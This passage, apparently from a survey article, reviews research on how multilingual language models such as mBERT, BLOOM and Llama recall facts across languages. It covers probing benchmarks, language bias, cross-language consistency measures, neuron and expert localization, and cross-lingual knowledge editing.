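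The researchers checked whether machine-translated templates had lowered their scores much. Native speakers corrected the German, Hindi and Japanese templates, which raised the untyped scores by at most 1.3 points. The researchers then ran X-FACTR's hand-written templates with typed querying on 14 languages that both benchmarks cover. The average P@1 was 23% with the hand-written templates and 24% with the machine-translated ones. This is surprising, given how much work went into X-FACTR's grammar. It suggests that mBERT could choose among candidates without correct word endings, although an average over 14 languages can hide problems in some languages.

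The finding may not carry over to generative models. In *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks*, Semenov and Sennrich (2025) found that translating whole sentences raised Llama 2's recall in seven of nine languages. One of mLAMA's Czech templates asks for a country's "kapitál", which means financial capital rather than capital city.

### How mBERT did in 53 languages

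Because each language has a different set of facts, Kassner and colleagues compared mBERT with itself:

relative score in language L = (P@1 in L) / (P@1 in English on the facts available in L)

If mBERT got 14% right in Finnish and 28% of the same facts right in English, its relative score in Finnish would be 50%. Comparing scores on the same facts removes the advantage of a language whose translated facts happen to be famous. Relative scores ranged from about 20% to almost 100%, and mBERT reached at least 60% of its English score in 21 of the 53 languages.

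The comparison still favors English in one respect, because LAMA's one-token objects can take several tokens in other languages. Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024) re-tested mBERT on mLAMA in *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models* and found that it tended to score lower in languages where the answers took more tokens.

mBERT scored 35.0% on mLAMA's English facts and at most 13.9% on X-FACTR's, although it is the same model in both cases. The two benchmarks differ in almost every choice that affects a score.

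| | X-FACTR | mLAMA |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | 23 | 53 |
| Templates | Hand-written, inflected | Machine-translated, fixed |
| Facts | New sample from T-REx | LAMA's, with one-token objects in English |
| Possible answers | Any sequence of tokens | Objects recorded for the relation |
| Score for several tokens | Sum of log probabilities | Mean of log probabilities |
| Main result | P@1 on each language's own facts | P@1 relative to English on the same facts |
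| mBERT's best P@1 in English | 13.9% | 35.0% |

mBERT can score low on X-FACTR because it failed to write a name it would have recognized among the candidates, while a high score on mLAMA can include lucky choices from a short list. The ranking of languages can also differ, because a language loses points on X-FACTR if its names are long or its facts are obscure, whereas mLAMA's relative scores correct for obscure facts and typed querying helps with long names. The comparison over 14 languages, which held the facts and the querying method constant, shows that the templates explain very little of the difference for mBERT.

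### The language of the question changes the guess

Kassner and colleagues also counted which objects mBERT chose most often for a relation when they asked about the same facts in four languages.

| Template | English | German | Dutch | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "[X] was created in [Y]" | Japan (170) | Germany (217) | Netherlands (172) | Italy (167) |
| "[X] is a legal term in [Y]" | India (12) | Germany (36) | Netherlands (22) | Italy (31) |
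| "[X] has the position of [Y]" | bishop (468) | economist (261) | mayor (400) | pastor (289) |
| "[X] plays [Y]" | guitar (431) | guitar (312) | piano (581) | harp (188) |
| "[X] is developed by [Y]" | Microsoft (177) | Microsoft (153) | Microsoft (200) | Microsoft (217) |
| "[X] is a member of [Y]" | FIFA (126) | FIFA (118) | FIFA (157) | FIFA (121) |

*mBERT's most frequent answer with typed querying, translated into English, with the number of facts for which it gave that answer.*

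mBERT's answers can depend on the language of the question, which the researchers call language bias. The bias is strongest when the answer is a country. For example, mBERT favors Italy when asked in Italian where something was created, and Germany when asked in German. For questions about software developers and memberships, it favors the same answer in all four languages.

This is the multilingual version of the prompt bias that Cao and colleagues found in English. Italian text probably mentions Italy more often than German text does, so Italy is a reasonable guess when a model continues an Italian sentence, but it is wrong when the sentence is about a Japanese video game.

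Current models' answers still vary with the language of the question, at least where the answer is disputed. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, asked 11 models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, about 21 contested inventions in 12 languages. The models named Alexander Popov as an inventor of the radio in 85% of answers in Russian and in about half of the answers in other languages. They named Guglielmo Marconi almost every time in every language. Across all the disputes, asking in the language associated with a claimant raised the odds that the models mentioned that claimant by about 80%.

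This is milder than what happened with mBERT. Only 4.6% of the answers presented one person as the undisputed inventor, so the Russian answers usually added Popov without dropping Marconi. A model that omits Popov in English may still store information about him. It may have learned which names people usually mention when they discuss the radio in English.

### Voting across languages

If mBERT's predictions are biased toward a different country in each language, combining them should cancel some of the errors. Kassner and colleagues queried mBERT for each fact in all the available languages and chose the object it predicted in the most languages.

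| | LAMA | LAMA-UHN |
|---|---|---|
| English BERT | 38.5 | 29.0 |
| mBERT, asked in English | 35.0 | 25.7 |
| mBERT, vote across languages | 41.1 | 32.1 |

*P@1 in percent with typed querying.*

Voting across languages scored about 6 points higher than querying mBERT in English alone, and it also beat the English-only BERT. The gain was just as large on LAMA-UHN, so it doesn't depend on names that give away the answer. The researchers take it as a sign that mBERT benefits from training on Wikipedias in 104 languages.

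The gain from voting across languages could also come from asking the same question many times. LPAQA raised BERT-base's score by several points by combining different English prompts for the same relation, and mLAMA's translations are in effect dozens of different wordings. Kassner and colleagues did not compare their vote with one over the same number of English paraphrases, so their result can't separate the two explanations.

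In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) made a comparison of this kind with newer models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o. A model reasoned about each question either 13 times in the question's language or once in each of 13 languages, and the majority answer counted. On general facts from Wikidata, accuracy was 54.6% for a single direct answer, 61.2% for 13 attempts in one language, and 72.3% for one attempt in each of 13 languages.

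Asking in several languages therefore helps more than repeating the question in one, but the benefit depends on the language of the original question. For questions in English, the vote across languages scored 74.1%, against 70.0% for 13 attempts in English. For questions in Japanese, it scored 72.1% against 53.3%. Most of the gain outside English seems to come from facts the model can already recall in its stronger languages. The smaller gain for English is closer to what Kassner and colleagues measured, and it suggests that other languages also supply some answers that are hard to retrieve in English.

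At least one of the 13 languages led to the right answer for 86.3% of the questions, though with so many attempts, some correct answers will be lucky guesses. The information was often available in the model even when the direct answer was wrong. Calderon and colleagues found something similar for facts that GPT-5 could recall only with reasoning.

### Do unequal scores mean separate storage?

Kassner and colleagues argue that mBERT has no common representation of an entity such as Paris across languages, because its scores are uneven and a model with such a representation should do about equally well in all of them. They see the language bias as further support, since knowledge that did not depend on language should lead to similar answers in every language.

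The argument assumes that storage is the only step that can differ between languages. To answer a question, a model must also recognize the subject's name, interpret the template and produce the object's name. Suppose that a model stores every fact once and that these steps succeed independently. Then

share right in L = share stored · a · b · c

where a, b and c are the success rates of the three other steps in language L. If each of them is 95% in English, the model can state about 86% of the facts it stores. If each is 80% in Finnish, it can state about 51%. Its relative score in Finnish is then just under 60%, which would put Finnish among mLAMA's 32 weak languages, although the model has only one store and has lost nothing from it. The three rates are invented, but they show how modest differences in reading and writing a language can add up to a large gap.

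Language bias allows a similar explanation. Suppose that the score of an answer o is the sum of two parts:

score of o in L = evidence from the stored fact + the template's preference for o in L

Suppose the stored fact favors Japan over Italy by 1 point, the Italian template favors Italy by 2, and the German template favors neither. The model then answers Japan in German and Italy in Italian, using the same stored fact. If the stored fact favored Japan by 4 points, the model would answer Japan in both languages. We would therefore expect language bias wherever the model's information is weak or missing, whether or not the languages share a store of facts. The bias would be stronger evidence of separate storage if it also changed the answers to facts that the model recalls confidently in several languages.

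A simple version of separate storage doesn't fit the scores well either. If mBERT stored facts separately for each language, learning them from that language's Wikipedia, larger Wikipedias should produce clearly better results. Kassner and colleagues plotted P@1 against the number of articles and saw no clear trend. Zhao and colleagues measured the amount of text in several ways and found only moderate correlations, between 0.43 and 0.51. Differences in names and templates could obscure this relationship too.

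The number of articles is also a poor guide to how often a particular fact appears. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* reports that whether a model recalls a fact depends mainly on how often the fact appears in the training text, whatever the language. A model could therefore do badly in Finnish because few Finnish sentences state the facts in the test. That would be a difference in what the model learned in each language, which is close to what Kassner and colleagues had in mind. The pretraining study also found that English versions of some facts help models recall them in languages where they are rare, so what a model learns in each language can't be completely separate.

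mLAMA does rule out the idea that mBERT works like Wikidata, where a lookup in Italian and a lookup in Japanese reach the same entry equally well. Whether the difference arises in the entry or on the way to and from it is a question about the model's internal states. According to *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, which used activation patching, models enrich the subject in a way that doesn't depend on the language, while the step that extracts the object does. A model built like that could know the same things about Dante in every language and still be much better at naming his birthplace in some of them.

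## How much of the gap between languages comes from the test?

mBERT's low score in Japanese may mean that it lacks the facts in that language. The test may also be harder in Japanese, because the answers are longer, the prompts are clumsier, or the facts come mostly from other parts of the world. Researchers have examined each of these explanations. Together they account for much of the gap between languages, but not all of it.

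### Long answers

Zhao and colleagues gave mBERT the exact number of blanks for each mLAMA answer and let it fill them from its whole vocabulary. It got 19.1% of the facts right in English but only 1.3% in Japanese. Across languages, the share of facts it got right (P@1) correlated with the number of tokens in the answers at −0.81, compared with −0.74 for XLM-R.

| | Italian | Japanese | Afrikaans |
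|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, all answers | 16.94 | 1.34 | 12.05 |
| mBERT, one-token answers | 15.27 | 15.34 | 17.00 |
| One-token objects in mBERT's vocabulary | 1,675 | 126 | 498 |
| XLM-R, all answers | 10.80 | 4.78 | 8.17 |
| XLM-R, one-token answers | 13.67 | 14.73 | 16.58 |
| One-token objects in XLM-R's vocabulary | 923 | 244 | 333 |

*P@1 in percent on mLAMA, with counts of one-token objects.*

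On one-token answers, mBERT did as well in Japanese as in Italian. This comparison covers only 126 Japanese objects, though, and the facts behind them differ from the Italian ones. In Italian, mBERT did slightly worse on one-token answers than overall, so longer answers aren't always harder. The number of tokens in an answer also depends on how well the model's vocabulary covers the writing system, and more than 78% of mBERT's vocabulary is in Latin script.

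About twice as many Japanese objects are single tokens in XLM-R's vocabulary as in mBERT's. XLM-R scored more than three times as high as mBERT in Japanese, although it scored lower in Italian. This fits the token-count explanation, but the two models also differ in size and training text.

The method made long answers harder than necessary. mBERT had to predict all the tokens of an answer at once. In X-FACTR, this gave much worse results on long Chinese answers than filling in the most confident token first. Strict marking also lowered scores more in some languages than in others. When Zhao and colleagues tried several numbers of blanks and accepted extra words around the right answer, as in "Delhi, India" for "Delhi", the score rose from 19.1% to 22.6% in English, from 12.7% to 20.2% in French, and from 6.5% to 12.0% in Chinese. The French score went from 66% of the English score to 89%.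 Some of these gains may be luck, because the looser method gives the model several attempts at each fact.

Checking only the first token of an answer avoids the problem of length but counts some wrong answers as right. *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the generative model BLOOM. When asked in Chinese which continent Vinson Massif is on, BLOOM answered 南美洲 (South America) instead of 南极洲 (Antarctica). Both names begin with the same token, so a first-token test would accept the answer.

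### The amount of text

The amount of Wikipedia text in a language correlated only moderately with mBERT's score (0.43 to 0.51). The best of Zhao and colleagues' five measures, the total size of the article summaries, accounts for only 26% of the variation between languages, compared with 66% for the number of tokens. The two explanations overlap, so these shares can't be added.

mBERT did slightly better in Afrikaans than in Japanese, even on one-token answers, although Zhao and colleagues estimate that it had ten times as much training data in Japanese. Neither the length of the answers nor the amount of text explains that difference.

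### Facts from other regions

LAMA and X-FACTR both rely on T-REx, which covers only facts matched to the English Wikipedia. Across 26 relations that involve a person or a place, *DLAMA* (Keleg and Magdy, 2023) found that 63.6% of LAMA's facts and 62.7% of X-FACTR's concerned 21 Western countries. An Arabic translation of LAMA therefore mostly tests whether a model can recall facts about Western countries in Arabic.

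A skewed set of facts can also favor other languages over English. On mLAMA's questions about religion, mBERT scored 54.6% in Russian and 1.5% in English. The recorded answer is Islam for just over half of the facts, so a model that usually gives this answer scores well. The English template, "[X] is affiliated with the [Y] religion", calls for a word like "Muslim" or "Christian", which the test marks as wrong.

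DLAMA draws its facts directly from Wikidata and compares Western countries with Arab, Asian and South American ones. For each of 20 relations, it takes up to 1,000 facts per region, starting with the subjects with the longest Wikipedia articles. It accepts every valid object Wikidata lists, including broader ones such as "English" for "American English".

| Facts about | Local language | mBERT, local language | mBERT, English | Local-language BERT | English BERT |
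|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab countries | Arabic | 13.7 | 21.2 | 33.6 | 27.5 |
| Western countries | Arabic | 15.1 | 37.7 | 23.0 | 31.3 |
| Asian countries | Korean | 16.4 | 33.0 | 22.1 | 38.3 |
| Western countries | Korean | 28.5 | 39.9 | 19.5 | 31.9 |
| South American countries | Spanish | 25.4 | 27.0 | 16.0 | 26.9 |
| Western countries | Spanish | 33.8 | 37.6 | 26.5 | 31.3 |

*P@1 in percent with typed querying. The Western facts differ slightly between the three tests.*

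The choice of facts can reverse the ranking of two models. English BERT beat the Arabic model by about 8 points on Western facts but trailed it by 6 points on Arab facts. About half of the Arabic model's lead comes from questions about citizenship, where English BERT scored 4.1% with LAMA's ungrammatical template. A better template might have removed much of the lead.

The ranking did not change for Korean or Spanish. English BERT beat the Korean model by 16 points on facts about Asia, partly because it so often guessed Japan as the country of origin. As a result, it got 79.7% of country-of-origin facts right for Asia and only 4.3% for the West. Without this relation, it would still have led by about 35% to 22%. The Asian set also covers 13 countries, and Korean is the main language of only two.

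mBERT did better in English on all six sets of facts. Its Arabic score was 40% of its English score on Western facts and 65% on Arab facts, so the Western bias does make Arabic look worse. But its Korean score fell from 71% of its English score on Western facts to 50% on Asian ones, and Spanish changed little. The choice of facts therefore can't be the general reason why mBERT recalls more in English.

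Yin, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *GeoMLAMA*, asked about customs and other common knowledge, such as the usual color of a wedding dress, in the United States, China, India, Iran and Kenya. They wrote the prompts in English, Chinese, Hindi, Persian and Swahili, and gave the models a list of possible answers. To avoid rewarding answers that are common everywhere, they scored each answer o as

s(o) = ℓ(o, prompt with the country) − ℓ(o, prompt without the country)

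where ℓ is the average log probability of the answer's tokens.

Across 11 multilingual models, Iran was the only country whose own language was most often the best one for questions about it. English was most often the best language for questions about both China and India, and Persian was the best for questions about the United States in every model.

Yin and colleagues have only thin evidence for their suspicion that people seldom write down what everyone around them already knows. They found "China", "rice" and "staple food" together 25 times in the English Wikipedia and 3 times in the Chinese one, but the English Wikipedia has 7.6 times as many sentences, so the rates are about the same. Most scores were between 30% and 40%, at most 15 points above chance, and each pair of country and language had only about 25 questions in five wordings. The results are good evidence against assuming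 that a country's own language works best, but they are too noisy to show which language does.

### Clumsy and indirect questions

In Semenov and Sennrich's tests, translating whole sentences instead of using fixed templates raised Llama 2's accuracy from 57.9% to 67.0% in Czech and from 51.2% to 58.6% in Russian, but left it at about 70% in Croatian. Bad grammar in the template prompts therefore makes the test understate recall, though not equally in every language.

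Even a grammatical question can be unlike ordinary text, where people often refer to things indirectly. In *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Liu, Xiong and Schütze (2026) asked models for the same facts both directly and through a short scene. The direct question might be "Where is Germany's capital located?" In the scene, an invented person arrives in Germany and heads to the country's political capital, and the model has to name the city.

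The study used 1,742 facts from KLAR, a dataset by Wang and colleagues that contains the same facts in every language. Nine open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters generated answers to prompts that began with three solved examples.

| | Llama-3.2-1B, direct | Through a scene | Llama-3.1-8B, direct | Through a scene | Gemma-3-12B, direct | Through a scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 79.6 | 74.9 | 84.1 | 84.0 | 84.1 | 82.8 |
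| Arabic | 46.7 | 36.2 | 71.3 | 70.0 | 74.4 | 73.4 |
| Japanese | 46.6 | 39.9 | 73.3 | 70.5 | 75.2 | 74.3 |
| Korean | 44.2 | 39.2 | 72.2 | 68.9 | 76.5 | 74.5 |
| Chinese | 40.4 | 36.0 | 68.3 | 64.8 | 69.8 | 69.2 |

*Accuracy in percent, averaged here over the study's nine relations.*

The scene made recall harder, especially for the smallest model, and accuracy fell much more for some relations than for others. On questions in Arabic about native languages, Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy fell from 60.0% to 35.4%, while accuracy on questions about continents changed little for most models. The invented name doesn't seem to be the problem. When common English, Arabic, Japanese, Korean or Chinese names replaced it in English prompts, accuracy differed by only about 1 point between name origins.

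Asking indirectly, with a scene, had little effect on the gap between languages, while model size had a much larger effect. Llama-3.2-1B scored 35 points higher in English than its average in the other four languages with direct questions, and 37 points higher with a scene. For Gemma-3-12B, the gap was 10 points with either form.

### Comparing answers

A model can score the same in two languages but get different facts right in each. Researchers therefore also measure how consistent its answers are across languages.

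A useful baseline is how often a model gives the same answer to paraphrases of a query in one language. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* measured this with mParaRel, which extends ParaRel's paraphrases to 46 languages. Five machine translation systems produced the templates. Native speakers reviewed samples in 11 languages, rejecting 16% of the templates and correcting another 20%.

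| mBERT | English | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of paraphrases with the same answer | 53 | 52 | 51 |
| Right answers | 35 | 15 | 27 |
| Pairs with the same, right answer | 28 | 10 | 20 |

*Percent, averaged over relations, without a full stop at the end of the prompt.*

Japanese looks almost as consistent as English, partly because mBERT often gave the same common but wrong answer to different wordings. Even adding a full stop lowered Chinese consistency from 51% to 46%. In English, mBERT gave different answers to nearly half of the pairs of wordings. Some of its disagreement between English and Japanese therefore probably comes from the change of wording rather than the change of language.

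To compare answers between languages, Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, introduced a measure called RankC. It compares how a model ranks all the candidate answers to the same question in two languages. For a question with N candidates, let Oⱼ be the share of the top j candidates that both rankings have in common. The consistency for that question is

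w₁O₁ + w₂O₂ + … + w_N O_N, with wⱼ = e^(N−j) / (e^(N−1) + … + e + 1)

RankC is the average over all questions. The weights fall quickly, so agreement on the top answer counts most. Qi and colleagues illustrate this with a question about the original language of *The Godfather* and three candidate answers. The model ranks them Italian, English, Russian when asked in English, and Italian, Russian, English when asked in Spanish.

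| j | Top j in common | Oⱼ | wⱼ | Oⱼ · wⱼ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Italian | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Italian | 1/2 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 3 | All three | 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The sum is 0.88, although the model predicted the wrong language both times. Such shared mistakes can come from a common bias, such as mBERT's tendency to predict Microsoft as a software developer. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) measures consistency with a rank correlation, and therefore also estimates separately how far correct answers carry over between languages.

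RankC is still in use, including in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026) and *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026).

Qi and colleagues applied the measure to BMLAMA, a set of 6,792 questions, each available in 17 languages and with about ten candidate answers. With ten candidates, two languages that always share the top answer score at least 63%, while two random rankings would score about 16% on average. XLM-R and mT5 averaged 32%, and the 3-billion-parameter version of BLOOM averaged 25%, which are both closer to the random score than to 63%.

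### What makes answers agree?

The best predictor of RankC was how many tokens two languages share. In a version of the test with 53 languages, the correlation was between 0.61 and 0.74, depending on the model and the text used to count shared tokens. RankC correlated less with how closely the languages are related (0.28–0.40) and how similar their grammar is (0.14–0.22).

Shared tokens could help a model apply what it learned in one language to another. They also make prompts in the two languages more alike, so a model may give the same answer simply because much of the input is the same. Qi and colleagues conclude that facts may spread between languages mainly through shared tokens. For example, BLOOM correctly gave London as David Cameron's workplace in Russian but answered Moscow in Ukrainian. Russian and Ukrainian share many tokens overall, but these two prompts shared few.

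In a small experiment, Qi and colleagues tried to separate shared tokens from shared facts. They chose facts whose subject and object had the same tokens in every language tested, then used ROME to edit them in BLOOM in English. One edit associated Steve Jobs with Microsoft instead of Apple. When BLOOM had to choose between the two companies, its normalized score for Apple fell from 0.93 to 0.12 in Spanish, but only from 0.95 to 0.81 in Hungarian. The edits carried over to Spanish and Vietnamese, which had a high RankC with English, in all six examples, while Hungarian and Greek changed much less. However, BLOOM's official training languages don't include Hungarian or Greek, so the experiment may mostly show that edits spread better to languages the model has learned well.

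Model size seemed to help little. Average RankC rose from 23.1% in the smallest BLOOM model, with 560 million parameters, to 26.3% in one with 7.1 billion, while accuracy rose from 21.1% to 27.8%. But BLOOM officially covers only seven of the 17 languages, which probably lowered the average at every size.

Agreement between languages must rise once accuracy is high enough, as it is in some newer models. Gemma-3-12B answered 84.1% of KLAR's direct questions correctly in English and 75.2% in Japanese. These percentages add up to 159.3, so it must have been right in both languages for at least 59% of the facts. For Llama-3.2-1B, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 26%. This measure differs from RankC, but it means the flat trend in BLOOM is a poor guide to stronger models.

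### Where English still leads

The comparison on KLAR controls for several problems with the test. The facts are the same in every language, each relation has one right answer, and the models can write answers longer than one token. Gemma-3-12B still scores 10 points higher in English, but this lead varies greatly across relations.

| Answer to a direct question | English | Average of the other four | Difference |
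|---|---|---|---|
| City of a headquarters | 92.2 | 64.7 | 27.5 |
| Capital | 92.6 | 71.4 | 21.2 |
| Country or state a city is the capital of | 84.9 | 66.9 | 18.0 |
| Country of citizenship | 78.3 | 69.2 | 9.1 |
| Continent | 91.5 | 82.7 | 8.9 |
| Native language | 98.5 | 91.5 | 7.0 |
| Official language | 66.3 | 61.4 | 4.9 |
| Language a person used | 80.8 | 76.5 | 4.3 |
| Manufacturer | 71.4 | 81.4 | −10.0 |

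*Accuracy in percent for Gemma-3-12B, calculated from the results of Liu and colleagues.*

English leads by only 4 to 7 points when the answer is a language, but by 21 to 28 points when it is a city. A model can often guess a language from a country or a person's name, which may hide gaps in what it recalls, while a city is much harder to guess. English trails when the answer is a manufacturer, but this is weak evidence because there are only 35 such facts.

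Scoring could still explain part of the difference for cities. The study counts an answer as right only if it begins with the recorded name, and foreign city names can have several spellings in Arabic or Japanese. But spelling variants are unlikely to account for a gap of more than 20 points on capitals. For some of these cities, the model apparently can recall the fact in English but not in another language. Either it never connected the fact with that language, or it did but could not produce the name.

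## Is a fact shared between languages, or learned separately in each?

A model that names Dante's birthplace in both Italian and German may store one copy of the fact or a separate copy for each language, and it may have learned the fact from text in both languages or in only one. Zhao and colleagues distinguish three possibilities, which lead to different predictions.

| | Training text that must state the fact | Effect of changing the fact through Italian |
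|---|---|---|
| Separate copies | Italian and German | German answer stays the same |
| Shared representation, learned from both languages | Italian and German | German answer changes too |
| Transfer from one language to the other | Italian or German | German answer changes too |

Experiments on a trained model can help distinguish separate copies of a fact from a shared representation, but detecting transfer between languages requires knowing what was in the training text. A model may also combine separate copies, shared representations and transfer.

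Researchers use the term "language-independent" in two conflicting senses. Zhao and colleagues use it for separate copies of a fact in each language, because the languages don't depend on each other, while other researchers use it for neurons that several languages share.

### Comparing active neurons

Zhao and colleagues recorded the activity of mBERT's units at the blank for facts it got right in several languages. For each fact, they picked the 50 units whose activity differed most from their average for other facts with the same relation. For "William Pitt the Younger used to work in ___", the English and German patterns were similar, as were the Indonesian and Malay ones, but the two pairs differed from each other. The researchers conclude that mBERT can share a fact between some languages and keep it separate in others.

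The overlap between two languages is the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The average was 0.24 across the 30 languages in which mBERT did best, or about 19 of the 50 units. For English and Chinese it was 0.21, or about 17 units. Two random sets of 50 would typically share fewer than one, since mBERT has thousands of units.

The overlap may come from the answer rather than the fact. "London" is spelled the same in all four languages in the Pitt example, and the facts with similar patterns in English and Chinese often contained a shared token, such as "Google". Comparing Pitt with another politician who worked in London would help distinguish the two explanations. The evidence is also only correlational, because a unit can be active without affecting the answer.

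Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, changed the neurons' activity to see what happened. They used a version of the attribution method for finding knowledge neurons, and kept the neurons that scored highly for the same fact in both English and Chinese. In mBERT and the generative model mGPT, most of these were in the last one or two layers. The researchers then suppressed and boosted them and computed

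score = (change in the fact's probability) / (change in an unrelated fact's probability)

They added the scores from the two tests, so neurons that affected both facts equally would get a total of 2.

| Neurons changed | mBERT, English facts | mBERT, Chinese facts | mGPT, English facts | mGPT, Chinese facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found in both languages | 2.36 | 7.18 | 2.54 | 8.87 |
| Found with the other language's prompts | 2.14 | 2.29 | 2.40 | 2.35 |
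| Both languages' neurons, one set after the other | 3.80 | 4.09 | 4.29 | 3.65 |

The neurons common to both languages had a fairly specific effect on Chinese facts, but affected English facts only slightly more than unrelated ones. Neurons found with prompts in one language had little specific effect on facts in the other, which is closer to what we would expect if each language had its own copy of a fact. Each unrelated fact also had a different relation, so a high score could come from neurons that help with capitals in general rather than with the capital of Tanzania in particular.

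Chen and colleagues also found pairs of neurons that could stand in for each other. Switching off either one made little difference, but switching off both greatly lowered the probability of the right answer. They also found such pairs in BERT and GPT-2, which are not multilingual, so two sets of neurons for one fact aren't necessarily copies for two languages.

### Neurons for a language

Some neurons respond to a language whatever the text is about. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, looked for them in Llama-3.1-8B and three other models, using text in 21 languages. They measured how often each feed-forward unit was active in each language, converted these rates into shares p₁, p₂, … that add up to 1, and computed the entropy

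H = −Σ pₗ log pₗ

A unit has low entropy if it is active mainly in one or two languages. In Llama, most low-entropy units were in layers 17 to 28. Swedish and Danish shared 290 of them, about three quarters of each language's set, while Chinese and Hindi had little overlap with languages in Latin script.

To test what the units do, the researchers silenced the units for a question's language and boosted those for another language. They used six simple questions, such as "What is your name?". With the best settings, Llama produced answers in the intended language 55% of the time. For example, it responded in Japanese to a German question asking how it was today.

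These neurons help determine the language of the answer but don't supply Dante's birthplace, so researchers looking for where facts are stored can mistake them for part of a fact. A unit that is active for "Dante nacque a ___" but not for the German version may be a unit for Italian rather than part of an Italian copy of the fact.

### Experts that several languages need

Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) tried to exclude such language effects in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*. In the two models they studied, GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B, nearly every layer has 128 small feed-forward blocks, called experts, instead of one large one, and a router selects eight of them for each token.

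The researchers asked 783 questions in 12 to 42 languages, depending on the dataset. When a model answered a question correctly in some languages and wrongly in others, they looked for experts that were used more in the languages with correct answers. To find them, they subtracted each language's average use of every expert and ignored experts that were used heavily for many questions. They then switched off the remaining experts and asked the question again in every language.

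| | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions for which the method found experts | 381 | 325 |
| Experts switched off per question, on average | 20.4 | 16.7 |
| Right answers lost | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Right answers lost with another question's experts off | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Right answers lost with random experts off | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Questions the model no longer got right in any language | 69 | 38 |

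GLM answered these questions correctly in about ten languages on average before any experts were removed. Removing the same 20 or so of its 5,760 experts made nearly half of those answers wrong. This would be very unlikely if each language had a fully separate copy of the fact, so it is the best evidence here that the model uses some of the same components to recall a fact in different languages.

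The experts may store the fact or help with another step, such as recognizing the subject. Bandarkar and colleagues say their method can't distinguish between these. The method also works only for facts that the model recalls inconsistently. When a model was right about a fact in more than 80% of the languages, switching off the experts did much less damage. The model may have several ways to reach the answer in those cases, some of which could be specific to one language.

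### Editing a fact in one language

In *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024) tested whether models of about 7 billion parameters share stored facts across 13 languages. In each language, they took 500 facts that a model could recall, edited the model to replace each answer with a false one, and checked whether the false answer also appeared in the other languages.

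Of the models tested, BLOOM shared the most facts between languages with different scripts. When it could recall a fact in one of these languages, it could recall the same fact in the other 36% of the time on average, but only 8.4% of successful edits carried over from one to the other. Edits spread most easily between languages with the same script, such as Russian and Ukrainian. Russian, Ukrainian and Bulgarian shared more edits with each other than with Latin-script languages, even though their correct answers overlapped more with those of the Latin-script languages. So overlap in correct answers is a poor guide to whether two languages share facts internally.

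Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, studied why edits fail to spread across languages in two newer models. They edited facts in English and counted an edit as successful in another language if the new answer became more probable than the old one there. With AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME, success on CounterFact in Llama-3.1-8B was 97% in English, 90% in German, 59% in Hindi, 58% in Chinese and 54% in Urdu. Choosing between the two answers at random would give about 50%, so the edits may have had very little effect in Hindi, Chinese and Urdu.

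The explanation is easiest to follow for ROME. An English edit adds a vector r₁ to the edited layer's output when the input is the English key k₁. A Hindi prompt about the same subject produces a different key, k₂, so the edit adds only αr₁, where

α = (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₂) / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁)

and C summarizes the layer's other keys. Editing the fact directly in Hindi would have added a vector r₂. This can be split into a part along r₁, written γr₁, and a part at right angles to it, r₂⊥. The relative size of the error is then

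|r₂ − αr₁|² / |r₁|² = (γ − α)² + |r₂⊥|² / |r₁|²

At layer 20, α averaged 0.025 for Hindi, so a Hindi prompt received only about 2.5% of the English change. γ averaged 0.23, and r₂⊥ was about 0.90 times as long as r₁. Putting these averages into the formula gives roughly 0.04 + 0.81, so most of the error comes from the edit's direction, and making the English edit stronger would not fix it. German received much more of the change (α = 0.21), but its r₂⊥ was about as large.

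Verma and colleagues then trained Llama to give the same subject similar internal states in different languages. This raised α for Hindi to 0.62, but ROME's success rate in Hindi stayed at about 50%. The success rate rose from 47% to 59% in Urdu and fell from 73% to 61% in German. An edit can therefore reach the right place in the layer and still fail to produce the new answer.

Other studies of editing disagree about how well edits spread between languages. *CLM-Bench* (2026) also found that the changes needed in two languages point in almost unrelated directions. *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (2025) reports that edits made with its method can spread to languages in which the model never saw them.

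Failed transfer of an edit is weak evidence that a model stores separate copies. The vector r₁ has to make the model produce an English name and r₂ a Hindi one, so they could point in different directions even if both languages drew on a common store earlier in the network. Verma and colleagues say that their results don't rule out shared representations. Hase and colleagues also showed that an edit can work in a layer that apparently doesn't hold the original fact. Successful transfer can mislead too, because names spelled alike in two languages would produce similar keys whether or not the languages share the fact.

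### Right answers with no source in the language

A more direct way to detect transfer is to find facts that a model predicts correctly in a language whose training text doesn't contain them. Zhao and colleagues looked for such facts by searching the Wikipedia editions that mBERT was trained on. They counted a fact as present if its subject and object appeared together in a passage of up to 512 tokens.

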